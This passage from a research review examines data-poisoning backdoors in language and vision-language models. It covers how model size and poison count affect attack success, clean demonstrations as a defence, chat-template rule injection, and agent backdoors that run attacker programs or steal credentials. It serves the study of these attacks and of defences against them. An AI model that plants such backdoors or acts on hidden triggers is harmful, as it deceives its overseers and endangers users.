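The Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues estimated the probability of this trend at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor. The smallest Gemma-2 was unusually vulnerable compared with other models of similar size, so the trend may reflect that model in particular. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may explain its vulnerability.

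Without Gemma-2, the average effect of size is also statistically significant for the backdoor after every epoch except the first. But excluding the only family that goes against a trend is bound to strengthen it, so the result for all eight families is more reliable.

### A near-constant number of documents

These studies fine-tuned existing models on a fixed dataset. Developers who train larger models from scratch usually use more data, which could dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this possibility on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including three runs per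 setting and some extra datasets.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

The number of documents needed may still vary somewhat with model size. The researchers tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the results would look the same if one model needed 110 documents and another needed 240.

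They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, so the amount of clean data mattered little even when the model's size stayed the same.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1,000 and 100,000 samples to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Under the formula they fitted to the attack success rate, 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate only from about 30 to 34. They warn that other formulas could also fit their results.

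### What each experiment held constant

An attacker can poison either the 600M or the 13B model with 250 documents of average length, about 420,000 tokens in total. These make up 0.0035% of the smaller model's 12 billion training tokens but only 0.00016% of the larger model's 260 billion, a poisoning rate about 22 times lower. If a successful attack required the same rate at both sizes, the attacker would need about 5,400 documents for the larger model.

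The experiments differ in which of these quantities they vary with model size. The table includes *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3 models.

| Study | Number of poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Training data | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Same at every size | Same at every size | Same at every size | Easier to poison in one attack, harder in another |
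| Bowen and colleagues | Same at every size | Same at every size | Same at every size | Easier on average |
| Souly and colleagues | Same at every size | Falls with size | Grows with size | About equally easy |
| Hu and colleagues, main test | Same at every size | Same at every size | Same at every size | Easier |

A simple formula shows how all these results could be true. Let k be the number of poisoned samples an attack needs, N the number of parameters and D the amount of clean data, and suppose that

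k ∝ Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ

If D is fixed, a positive b means that larger models need fewer poisoned samples, as Bowen and colleagues' average trend suggests. If D grows in proportion to N, k is proportional to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ, so it stays constant when a equals b. Souly and colleagues give a similar explanation, that larger models learn fast enough to make up for the dilution of poisoned samples in a larger dataset.

The results suggest that both exponents are small for the gibberish attack. Changing the amount of data at a fixed model size made little difference, so a must be close to zero. If b were large, the 13B model would have needed far fewer documents than the 600M model, and 100 might well have been enough.

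The OpenFlamingo experiment used the same fine-tuning data and 116 poisoned samples at each model size. It resembles the experiments with fixed data, so the finding that larger models can be easier to poison is more relevant to it than the finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned samples.

Training length and learning rate also matter. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so each poisoned sample appeared ten times, while Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for one epoch. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 samples, raising the learning rate 16-fold lowered the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR above 80% from 90 to 20. A fixed number of poisoned samples is therefore meaningful only for a particular training setup.

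### Success in any of 32 attempts

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. There were roughly 500,000 such documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The researchers then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path.

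The abstract gives an ASR of roughly 92% for the 4B model. This is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the malicious command. If each answer independently has a probability p of containing it, the probability of at least one success in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.08 and n = 32, this is about 93%, so a model could get the same score even if the trigger had no effect 92% of the time.

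The 4B model did much better, with the command appearing in 50.9% of its individual answers. The table compares the two measures at each size, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows what the any-of-32 rate would be if every answer had the average chance of success.

| Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 (%) | Successful answers (%) | Any-of-32 rate with equal chances (%) |
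|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 1.7B | 51.9 | 10.9 | 98 |
| 4B | 92.7 | 50.9 | Almost 100 |

The measured any-of-32 rates are below those in the last column, so the successes must be concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. At 1.7B, for example, the rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% between runs. The ranges for 0.6B and 1.7B overlap, but the worst 4B run, at 87.9%, was better than every run of the smaller models, so the 4B model's advantage is fairly secure even with only three runs.

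The apparent effect of size depends greatly on the measure. The 4B model's rate is about 7 times that of the 0.6B model when one of 32 answers is enough, but about 70 times when each answer counts separately.

Hu and colleagues prefer the any-of-32 rate because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That rate is a reasonable measure of danger, but the ASR of a VLM is usually the share of single answers that succeed, so 50.9% is the better figure to compare with VLM results.

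When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads, the any-of-32 rate also rose with model size, but only from 2.1% to 10.5%. The trend nearly disappeared when the poisoned documents showed example conversations instead of stating the rule in prose. With example conversations and the rare string, all three models had rates of about zero.

In additional runs, Hu and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and gave larger models more data, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run, so the number that is enough to produce gibberish was not enough to produce a specific action that must survive further training. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 rate was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. There was only one run per size, so these results are not evidence of a peak at 1.7B, but they don't show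 a steady rise with size either.

### How general is the size effect?

In other recent experiments, the effect of model size is less regular. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same numbers of poisoned samples, and reports that the larger model needs fewer to learn the backdoor. But the figures for the smaller model come from a single run, as do those for the larger model at 20 or more poisoned samples.

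*ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady trend between 1 and 70 billion parameters. An attack that made models misclassify text worked almost perfectly at 1B and 4B and well at 7B, 12B and 70B, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The same model was among the easiest to train to comply with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 has no versions at 1B, 4B, 7B or 12B, so the models compared differ in family as well as size.

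*Kerkoporta* (2026) tested backdoors in coding agents and found no consistent gain from a larger model. The poisoning rate mattered much more on tasks unlike those in training. At rates up to 10%, the backdoor never worked on such tasks, although it sometimes worked on familiar ones. Higher rates greatly increased its success. An attacker may therefore need far more poisoned data to make a backdoor work in new situations, even if a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough on the training tasks.

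The number of poisoned samples needed varies more between attacks than it appears to vary between model sizes. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned samples for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples. The backdoor in Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues' *SilentCall* (2026), which makes an agent steal passwords and other credentials, required many more. In 161 fine-tuning runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it often did from about 1,000 or more.

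Near this threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training losses, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Carlini and Terzis's 5-million-parameter models showed a similar mix of success and failure. Chance could have had a similar effect on the OpenFlamingo comparison.

### Faster learning or greater capacity?

The usual explanation for a size effect is that larger models learn more from each example. Wan and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence, since their larger models needed fewer training epochs to reach the same rate of misclassification. Earlier research found the same advantage in ordinary language modelling. Poisoned samples are rare and contradict most of the data, so a model that learns quickly from few examples should also learn a backdoor quickly.

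If learning speed were the only difference between smaller and larger models, longer training should shrink the effect of size. In Bowen and colleagues' regressions, the effect of size on the backdoor was 0.029 after two epochs and 0.024 after five, a decrease well within the margin of error. For harmful answers, the effect stayed at about 0.06. These results are only weak evidence against the speed explanation, because five epochs may be too few for smaller models to catch up.

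The results of Souly and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a large difference in learning speed, because models of different sizes acquired the gibberish backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. Larger models had also seen more clean data by then, which could have slowed their learning of the backdoor, but the tests with half and twice the data suggest this effect was small.

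Bowen and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for harmful answers, which is that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. That wouldn't explain a backdoor that produces gibberish or a banana caption. They propose testing the idea by comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviours.

Greater capacity is a separate explanation, since a small model may have too few parameters to store an extra rule without harming its ordinary performance. The best evidence is that Carlini and Terzis's 1-million-parameter models never acquired the backdoor. But capacity seems unlikely to limit a simple backdoor in a modern language model, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter models.

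Wan and colleagues also describe early stopping and a lower learning rate as ways to reduce a model's effective capacity. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten lowered misclassification from 92.8% to 21.4%, and a learning rate ten times lower brought it to 29.9%. Both changes give the model less opportunity to learn but leave its number of parameters the same, so the results are better evidence that backdoors take time to learn than that they need a large model.

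Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training on clean data. This could explain their results, but they couldn't easily separate learning from retention. A newly pretrained model hasn't yet been trained on the conversation format used in the test, so it may show a low attack success rate even if it has learned the association.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a theoretical mechanism for why so little poison is needed, based on a model with a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength α needed for a given ASR depends on the poisoning rate π. If the model's features are fixed, α is proportional to π^(−1/2), but if the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, α is proportional to π^(−1/4). Reducing the poisoning rate 100-fold therefore requires a trigger 10 times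 as strong with fixed features, but only about 3 times as strong when the model can learn such a feature.

This only partly explains the near-constant number of documents. The poisoning rate fell 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. The formula for learned features would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but the same trigger worked at every size. The theory also doesn't include model size.

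It may be more informative about frozen image encoders, which resemble the fixed-feature case. This could help explain why conventional triggers needed so many poisoned samples in OpenFlamingo, although its connector can still learn.

### Trigger-processing attention heads at three sizes

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models of different sizes process a trigger internally. It covers three models from the Gaperon family, with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had built harmless backdoors into these models that switch the output from English to French or German.

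*Gaperon* (2025) reports that each trigger appeared in 25,600 training samples. The triggers worked in more than 89% of cases in the smallest model and more than 98% in the two larger ones. The success rate rose slightly with model size, within a range close to 100%.

Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads that process the trigger. They gave a model a text with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one head with its average output for the real trigger. If the foreign-language continuation then became much more likely, that head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads that normally control the output language, comparing foreign and English texts without a trigger.

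They then compared the ten most important heads in each group, using the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads in both groups ÷ number of heads in either group

J was between 0.18 and 0.43 across the three model sizes, or between three and six shared heads out of ten. For random groups, J would be below 0.01. Triggers therefore seem to work partly through components that the models already use to choose a language.

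Disabling the shared heads made German text much less predictable for the models, which supports this conclusion. It had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default language.

A backdoor that can reuse existing components needs little extra capacity, which is another reason to doubt that capacity limits simple backdoors in models of this size. Reuse is also compatible with faster learning in larger models, because the trigger only has to activate a behaviour the model already has. But all three models received the same large number of poisoned samples, so the experiment can't show which could have learned from fewer.

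Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms in the first quarter of the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to recognise languages from the 8B model's internal activity couldn't detect the trigger in the middle layers. The model may therefore carry the trigger in a form separate from ordinary French or German and convert it into a language signal only later. That study covers only the 8B model, so it is unknown whether the same happens in the smaller and larger models.

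## Clean and poisoned demonstrations in other models

The most detailed test of clean demonstrations against planted backdoors used text-only language models. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) considered a developer who builds a product on another company's model and writes the prompt but can't inspect or retrain the model. They put correctly labelled examples before each query and left the trigger in the query.

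These results are again only indirect evidence about VLMs because the triggers are text. But they cover many more triggers and settings than the OpenFlamingo test, which used zero to four clean demonstrations.

### Ten to thirty clean examples

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three classification tasks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, sort tweets into four emotions and sort questions into six types. The four triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a rewrite in Biblical style and an unusual sentence structure.

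Each few-shot prompt had five examples per class, or 10 for film reviews, 20 for tweets and 30 for questions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent without examples, with random examples, and with random examples that include a short explanation of the label.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1 → 17.3 → 10.3 | 30.6 → 7.7 → 6.0 | 99.2 → 39.5 → 12.0 |
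| Fixed sentence | 99.0 → 60.0 → 52.9 | 40.2 → 7.2 → 6.3 | 100 → 2.0 → 0.2 |
| Biblical style | 69.1 → 38.5 → 27.6 | 75.7 → 27.4 → 23.3 | 52.3 → 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Sentence structure | 100 → 55.0 → 40.5 | 90.9 → 23.8 → 23.1 | 100 → 5.7 → 0.2 |

Clean examples lowered the ASR in all twelve cases, but with randomly chosen examples, the fixed-sentence and unusual-structure triggers still worked on more than half of the film reviews. For three of the four triggers, the defence worked better on questions than on film reviews, perhaps partly because the question prompts had three times as many examples.

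No trigger was consistently the hardest to weaken. With random examples, the fixed sentence was the hardest to weaken for film reviews but one of the easiest for questions, while the rare word showed the opposite pattern.

These figures also allow a rough test of an assumption in the earlier calculation for OpenFlamingo, that demonstrations lower every backdoor's margin by the same amount. In that bell-curve model, the shift is

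δ = Φ⁻¹(ASR before) − Φ⁻¹(ASR after)

For film reviews with random examples, δ is about 3.3 standard deviations for the rare word, 2.1 for the fixed sentence and 0.8 for the Biblical style. The Biblical style was the weakest of these backdoors at the start but lost the least, so VL-Trojan's high starting ASR may not fully explain why it persisted in OpenFlamingo. The trigger itself could also matter, although feature separation in an image encoder can't explain differences between text triggers.

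The small shift for the Biblical style may be partly an artefact of the rewriting, which can obscure whether a review is positive. Some of the remaining "successes" may therefore be ordinary mistakes. Mo and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistakes on rewritten text.

They also tested backdoors whose trigger is in the instruction on Flan-T5-large, with a poisoning rate of 1% and only one example per class. For questions, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 1% with five of six triggers and from 89.8% to 33.4% with the sixth. For film reviews, it ended between 7.8% and 25.8%.

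### Choosing the examples

The ASR fell further as Mo and colleagues raised the number of examples from one to five per class, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. Shuffling the examples generally worked better than grouping them by class. A model tends to favour a label that appears repeatedly near the end of the prompt, and shuffling reduces this bias.

For film reviews, examples chosen for their similarity to the query did worse than random ones with every trigger. This may be because the retrieval tool compares whole texts, including the trigger, so some of the similarity it finds may be unrelated to the review's content.

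Three other retrieval tools gave broadly similar results. A fourth, Contriever, appeared to give no protection against three of the triggers. Its ASRs of 99.01%, 69.08% and 100% match those without any defence to two decimal places, although accuracy on clean reviews changed. A mistake in the table or in the runs seems more likely than a real failure of the defence.

Adding explanations to random examples made them more effective in all twelve comparisons. Mo and colleagues credit this to the model learning correct reasoning, as in a chain of thought. But in their sample prompt, each response gives the label before the reason. A model that copies this order chooses its answer before explaining it, so its own explanation can't have guided the choice.

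### Evidence or an unfamiliar format?

Explanations also change the form of the answer. The model was fine-tuned to reply to a single text with only a label, whereas the defended prompts contained up to 30 examples and sometimes required a full sentence. As in OpenFlamingo, the backdoor may weaken simply because the prompts differ from the fine-tuning data.

Mo and colleagues found that the format affects clean accuracy. On questions, it fell from 97.2% without demonstrations to 90.0% with 30. When they included demonstrations in the fine-tuning prompts too, clean accuracy with 30 demonstrations was 97.8%. That model also had a backdoor, but they don't report its ASR, so it is unclear how much of the defence depends on the format being unfamiliar. If its ASR stayed high, an attacker could get around the defence by adding demonstrations to the poisoned training samples.

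Changing the task had a similar effect without any examples. Mo and colleagues asked a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to describe each film review before classifying it. The ASR fell from 99.7% to 9.7% with the rare-word trigger, but only from 100% to 64.9% with the fixed-sentence trigger. Describing the review could direct the model to the review's content, but it also makes the answer's format differ from the one used in training, so this result fits both explanations.

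Demonstrations from other tasks can evidently weaken some backdoors too. The researchers drew examples for Llama 3 from a pool of 28 tasks and used a smaller model to estimate which would influence the answer most. These lowered the ASR of the Biblical style from 98.7% to 10.9%, while random film reviews lowered it to 32.0%. For the rare word, the examples from other tasks did worse than film reviews, with an ASR of 75.6% against 57.4%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 71.7%.

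The same rare-word attack's success rate fell to 17.3% in Llama 2 with random film reviews. Model size doesn't explain the gap between 17.3% and 57.4%, because the two models have nearly the same number of parameters. They come from different generations, and the number of examples may also have differed.

Clean examples worked less well when the model wrote free text. In these tests, the backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 respond negatively to any request about a chosen topic. The clean examples were neutral answers about a related topic, such as Google DeepMind when the target was OpenAI. Five random examples lowered the share of negative responses from 80.7% to 55.3% for OpenAI and from 48.6% to 38.2% for Joe Biden. In a clean model, the share was 5.9% for OpenAI and 1.1% for Biden.

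Captioning also produces free text, so the modest effect here may be a better guide to VLMs than the large effects in classification. The comparison is still loose. The trigger was the subject of the request rather than a pattern added to it, so the model couldn't ignore the trigger and still answer.

### One clean example in a vision transformer

The choice of clean example made almost no difference in a test on images. *Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) studied a vision transformer that takes and produces only images. Its prompt is a grid containing an example input, the matching output, a new input and a blank space. The model infers the task, such as brightening a dark photograph, from the example and fills in the blank.

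Abad and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce a plain green image when the new input contained a coloured square. For the brightening task, 121 poisoned samples were enough. This was about 0.06% of the 191,517 samples in the model's original training data, but 25% of the data for that task, and poisoning a smaller share of the task's data had little effect.

The researchers then tried 485 different clean examples in the prompt. They measured PSNR, which is higher when the output is closer to the correct image. PSNR was about 22 on clean inputs, but on triggered inputs it ranged from 7.2 with the worst example to 7.5 with the best. The main results list 12.84 for the same backdoor, so the averages may have been calculated differently. Even so, the narrow range suggests that no choice of example protects the model.

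Every prompt contained exactly one clean example, so this test doesn't show whether several would help. A prompt with none is impossible, because the model wouldn't know which task to do.

The attack can even depend on the clean example. When Abad and colleagues poisoned only the brightening task, a trigger in the photograph ruined the result if the example showed brightening, but had no effect if it showed segmentation, in which the model marks the objects in a picture. Poisoning segmentation also damaged depth estimation. The researchers tested only the large version of the transformer, which they expected to be the hardest to attack, so the results don't show how model size affects the attack.

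### Clean examples in the training data

Clean examples in the training data can have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned datasets that had little effect alone but planted a backdoor when combined with clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and then to continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A model can still pick up a trait from outputs like these if it starts from the same parameters as the model that produced them, an effect known from earlier research as subliminal learning. But a second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only on the lists, never answered ordinary questions in German.

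Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists, a model trained without clean ones answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

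With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. With 600 examples that paired the trigger name with outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B wrote like a person from the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with other user names and current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

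The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, German answers fell to zero. The number of poisoned samples also mattered. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), and the model could attribute the German to either. Let t be the weight it gives the task and r the weight it gives the trigger. With nₚ poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of exactly the same task, fitting the regression means minimising

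nₚ(1 − t − r)² + n_c t² + a t² + c r²

The first term is smallest when t and r add up to 1, which is when the model fits the poisoned examples. The second penalises the model for showing the trait on clean examples, which have the task but not the trigger. The last two penalise changes from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task affects far more of the input than a single name does, and a small change to the model is enough to exploit the task.

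Setting the derivatives to zero gives

r = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + n_c))

The test questions contain the name but not the number task, so only r makes the model answer in German. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, r is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Without clean data, nearly all the weight goes to the task. Clean examples penalize reliance on the task and shift the weight to the name. If the clean task only partly resembles the poisoned one, n_c has less effect.

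Clarke and colleagues chose these constants to illustrate the curve, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% isn't evidence for the account. The account does explain why the clean data must be similar and why the effect peaks at a mixture. It also predicts that r stays below a/(a + c), or about 3%, however much poisoned data the model receives, but Gemma-3-4b, the other language model in the study, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. The researchers treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

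The choice of optimiser, which the regression doesn't cover, also mattered. Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW.

### Why the two effects are compatible

Clean training data can help create a backdoor because training changes the model's parameters. With only poisoned examples, the model could learn to show the trait throughout the task or only when the trigger is present. Adding clean examples teaches it to link the trait to the trigger. Clean demonstrations in a prompt leave the parameters unchanged, so they can change only how strongly an association the model has already learned affects a single answer.

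The experiments also measure different things. Mo and colleagues tested backdoors on the tasks used to train them, whereas Clarke and colleagues mostly tested whether a trait spread to unrelated questions. The difference matters in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with a small image classifier, which they trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a patch added and the label 7. The classifier almost always read other patched images of these digits as 7, with or without clean data. But clean data made the backdoor more general, raising the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, even though these digits never had the patch in training.

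VL-Trojan taught its backdoor with pairs of pictures, but the backdoor also worked on single photographs. Clean contrast may have contributed to this, since the training data contained hundreds of clean samples for each poisoned one, although Liang and colleagues didn't test it. More clean data probably wouldn't have helped, because in the number-list experiment, adding clean data lowered the rate again once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. VL-Trojan's captioning batches averaged only 0.08.

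It is less obvious why clean demonstrations should weaken a backdoor at all. One approach treats them as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for, and Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe benign demonstrations as counter-evidence to harmful behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a backdoor rule applies would change as follows:

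odds after = odds before × P(demonstrations | backdoor) ÷ P(demonstrations | no backdoor)

Under a backdoor rule, the attacker's answer appears only when the trigger is present. A clean example is equally likely to have a correct answer with or without a backdoor, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a backdoor stay the same. An example with the trigger and a correct answer would be evidence against a backdoor.

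The drops that Mo and colleagues measured must therefore have a cruder cause, such as an unfamiliar format or a general push towards ordinary answers. Researchers who know the trigger could compare correct examples with and without it. If the examples with the trigger lowered the ASR much more than those without it, the model would be using the demonstrations as evidence about the rule itself.

### When the prompt carries the attack

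An attacker can also poison the demonstrations without changing the model's parameters. The attack stops working once those examples are removed from the prompt. A high attack success rate (ASR) in such experiments shows how readily a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, not how well it retains a backdoor from training.

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attack, ICLAttack, on language models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters. All of its demonstrations have correct labels. In one version, the attacker adds a trigger sentence to some of the negative film reviews in the demonstrations, and the model then tends to label any review containing that sentence as negative. In the other, the trigger is an unusual wording of the prompt around those demonstrations and the final query, so the user's own text doesn't need to contain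 anything suspicious.

The table gives the ASR on film reviews.

| Model | Trigger in the examples (%) | Trigger in the prompt wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| OPT 13B | 93.2 | 100 |
| OPT 30B | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| OPT 66B | 98.2 | 81.9 |
| MPT 7B | 99.7 | 95.7 |
| MPT 30B | 96.8 | 87.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 93.5 | 92.7 |
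| Falcon 180B | 86.6 | 80.8 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the ASR stays high at every size. In the MPT and Falcon families, though, it fell as model size increased for both triggers, and in all three families the largest model was the least affected by the prompt wording. This is roughly the opposite of the average trend when attackers poison the training data. The differences are modest, and some families have only two or three models, so the differences could reflect how well a particular set of examples suited each model.

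The attack's success also depends on where the trigger sentence appears. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, the ASR was 99.8% with it at the end of each review, 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% in random positions.

This may help explain a much weaker result in a later study, *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used one to three poisoned demonstrations as a comparison attack, with the trigger at the beginning. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the ASR on film reviews was between 51% and 53%. That figure includes reviews already in the target class, so a model unaffected by the trigger would score about 50%. Zhao and colleagues excluded those reviews and found that the ASR stayed above 90% only with more than four poisoned demonstrations. The trigger's position and the number of poisoned demonstrations could together account for most of the difference between the two studies.

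### Poisoned demonstrations with images

Hou and colleagues applied this kind of attack to multimodal prompts. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2V, all since superseded, on captioning, image classification and visual question answering. The triggers were natural conditions such as darkness or fog. For example, a poisoned demonstration paired a picture taken in the dark with a false description and stated an invented rule that called for that description.

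The model therefore didn't have to infer the association from the pictures. With the rule openly stated, 91.0% of o1's outputs mentioned it. When the prompt asked o1 to keep the rule out of its answers, this fell to 40.3%, while the ASR fell only from 97.5% to 93.8%. The experiment tests whether models follow a false instruction at least as much as it tests whether they learn from examples.

GPT-4o and o1 generally had higher ASRs than the other two models. Hou and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning makes a model easier to mislead in this way. The developers haven't published the models' sizes, so the comparison can't show an effect of parameter count.

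The study includes a small test of clean demonstrations in VLMs. Hou and colleagues report the ASR with one poisoned demonstration out of three or five, and with two out of 15 or 17. Taken literally, these counts mean that each pair differs only by two clean demonstrations. The table gives the ASR for captioning in percent.

| Model | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
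| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.3 | 73.1 | 86.2 | 83.5 |
| Grok-2V | 72.4 | 75.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 |

Across the three tasks, ASR was lower with the extra clean examples in 22 of 24 comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points. This consistency suggests a real effect, but even 15 clean examples left most of the attack's effect intact. Clean examples could affect a backdoor in the model's parameters differently, because here they compete with a rule written in the same prompt.

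### Clean examples against attacks in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested Mo and colleagues' defence against ICLAttack on film reviews, using OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. Clean examples lowered the average ASR from 94.3% to 83.7% for triggers in the examples and from 96.0% to 91.8% for triggers in the prompt wording. ASR fell most in the 30-billion-parameter model, from 85.2% to 52.8% for triggers in the examples, but stayed above 99% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model for both kinds of trigger. This is weak evidence that clean examples protect larger models better, because only one model showed a large drop for both kinds of trigger.

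The main attack in *BadTemplate* uses clean demonstrations with a malicious system prompt. The attacker alters the chat template, a file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, so that it silently adds a rule about the trigger to the system prompt. The demonstrations are in the user's prompt, with about four correctly labelled examples per class.

The attack succeeded despite these examples. With a trigger word, Wang and colleagues measured ASRs of 88.9% on film reviews for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 99.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The larger Llama also had the higher ASR on three of the four other datasets, but on product reviews its ASR was 35.6%, compared with 46.3% for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher ASRs of the commercial models they tested to better instruction-following. If so, a capable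 model would be more vulnerable to this attack for reasons unrelated to how well it learns from poisoned training data.

Clean examples don't conflict with the attacker's added rule, because none of them contains the trigger. A model can follow the examples on ordinary reviews and the added rule on triggered ones.

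## Other trigger types, model families and image domains

Changing the trigger, the model family or the training images can shift a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by more than 50 percentage points, even when model size stays about the same and the prompt has no demonstrations. If an experiment varies several things at once, readers could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of model size or prompt.

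### Five goals at one model size

*BackdoorVLM* compares two models of about the same size, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on five attacker goals:

- targeted refusal, where the model answers with a fixed refusal sentence
- malicious injection, where it answers normally and then adds a fixed phrase
- jailbreak, where it complies with harmful requests
- concept substitution, where it writes "banana" in place of "car"
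- perceptual hijack, where it answers as if the picture were the Mona Lisa

The training data contained about 200 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. The table gives the ASR in percent, for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

| Goal | Trigger word in the text | Blended (image) | SIG (image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100, 99.9 | 97.3, 64.3 | 0, 14.0 |
| Malicious injection | 100, 100 | 93.5, 29.9 | 0, 0 |
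| Jailbreak | 99.7, 100 | 95.4, 69.0 | 31.0, 34.6 |
| Concept substitution | 73.0, 77.5 | 70.2, 36.3 | 25.1, 23.4 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4, 99.0 | 93.8, 72.2 | 8.6, 4.5 |

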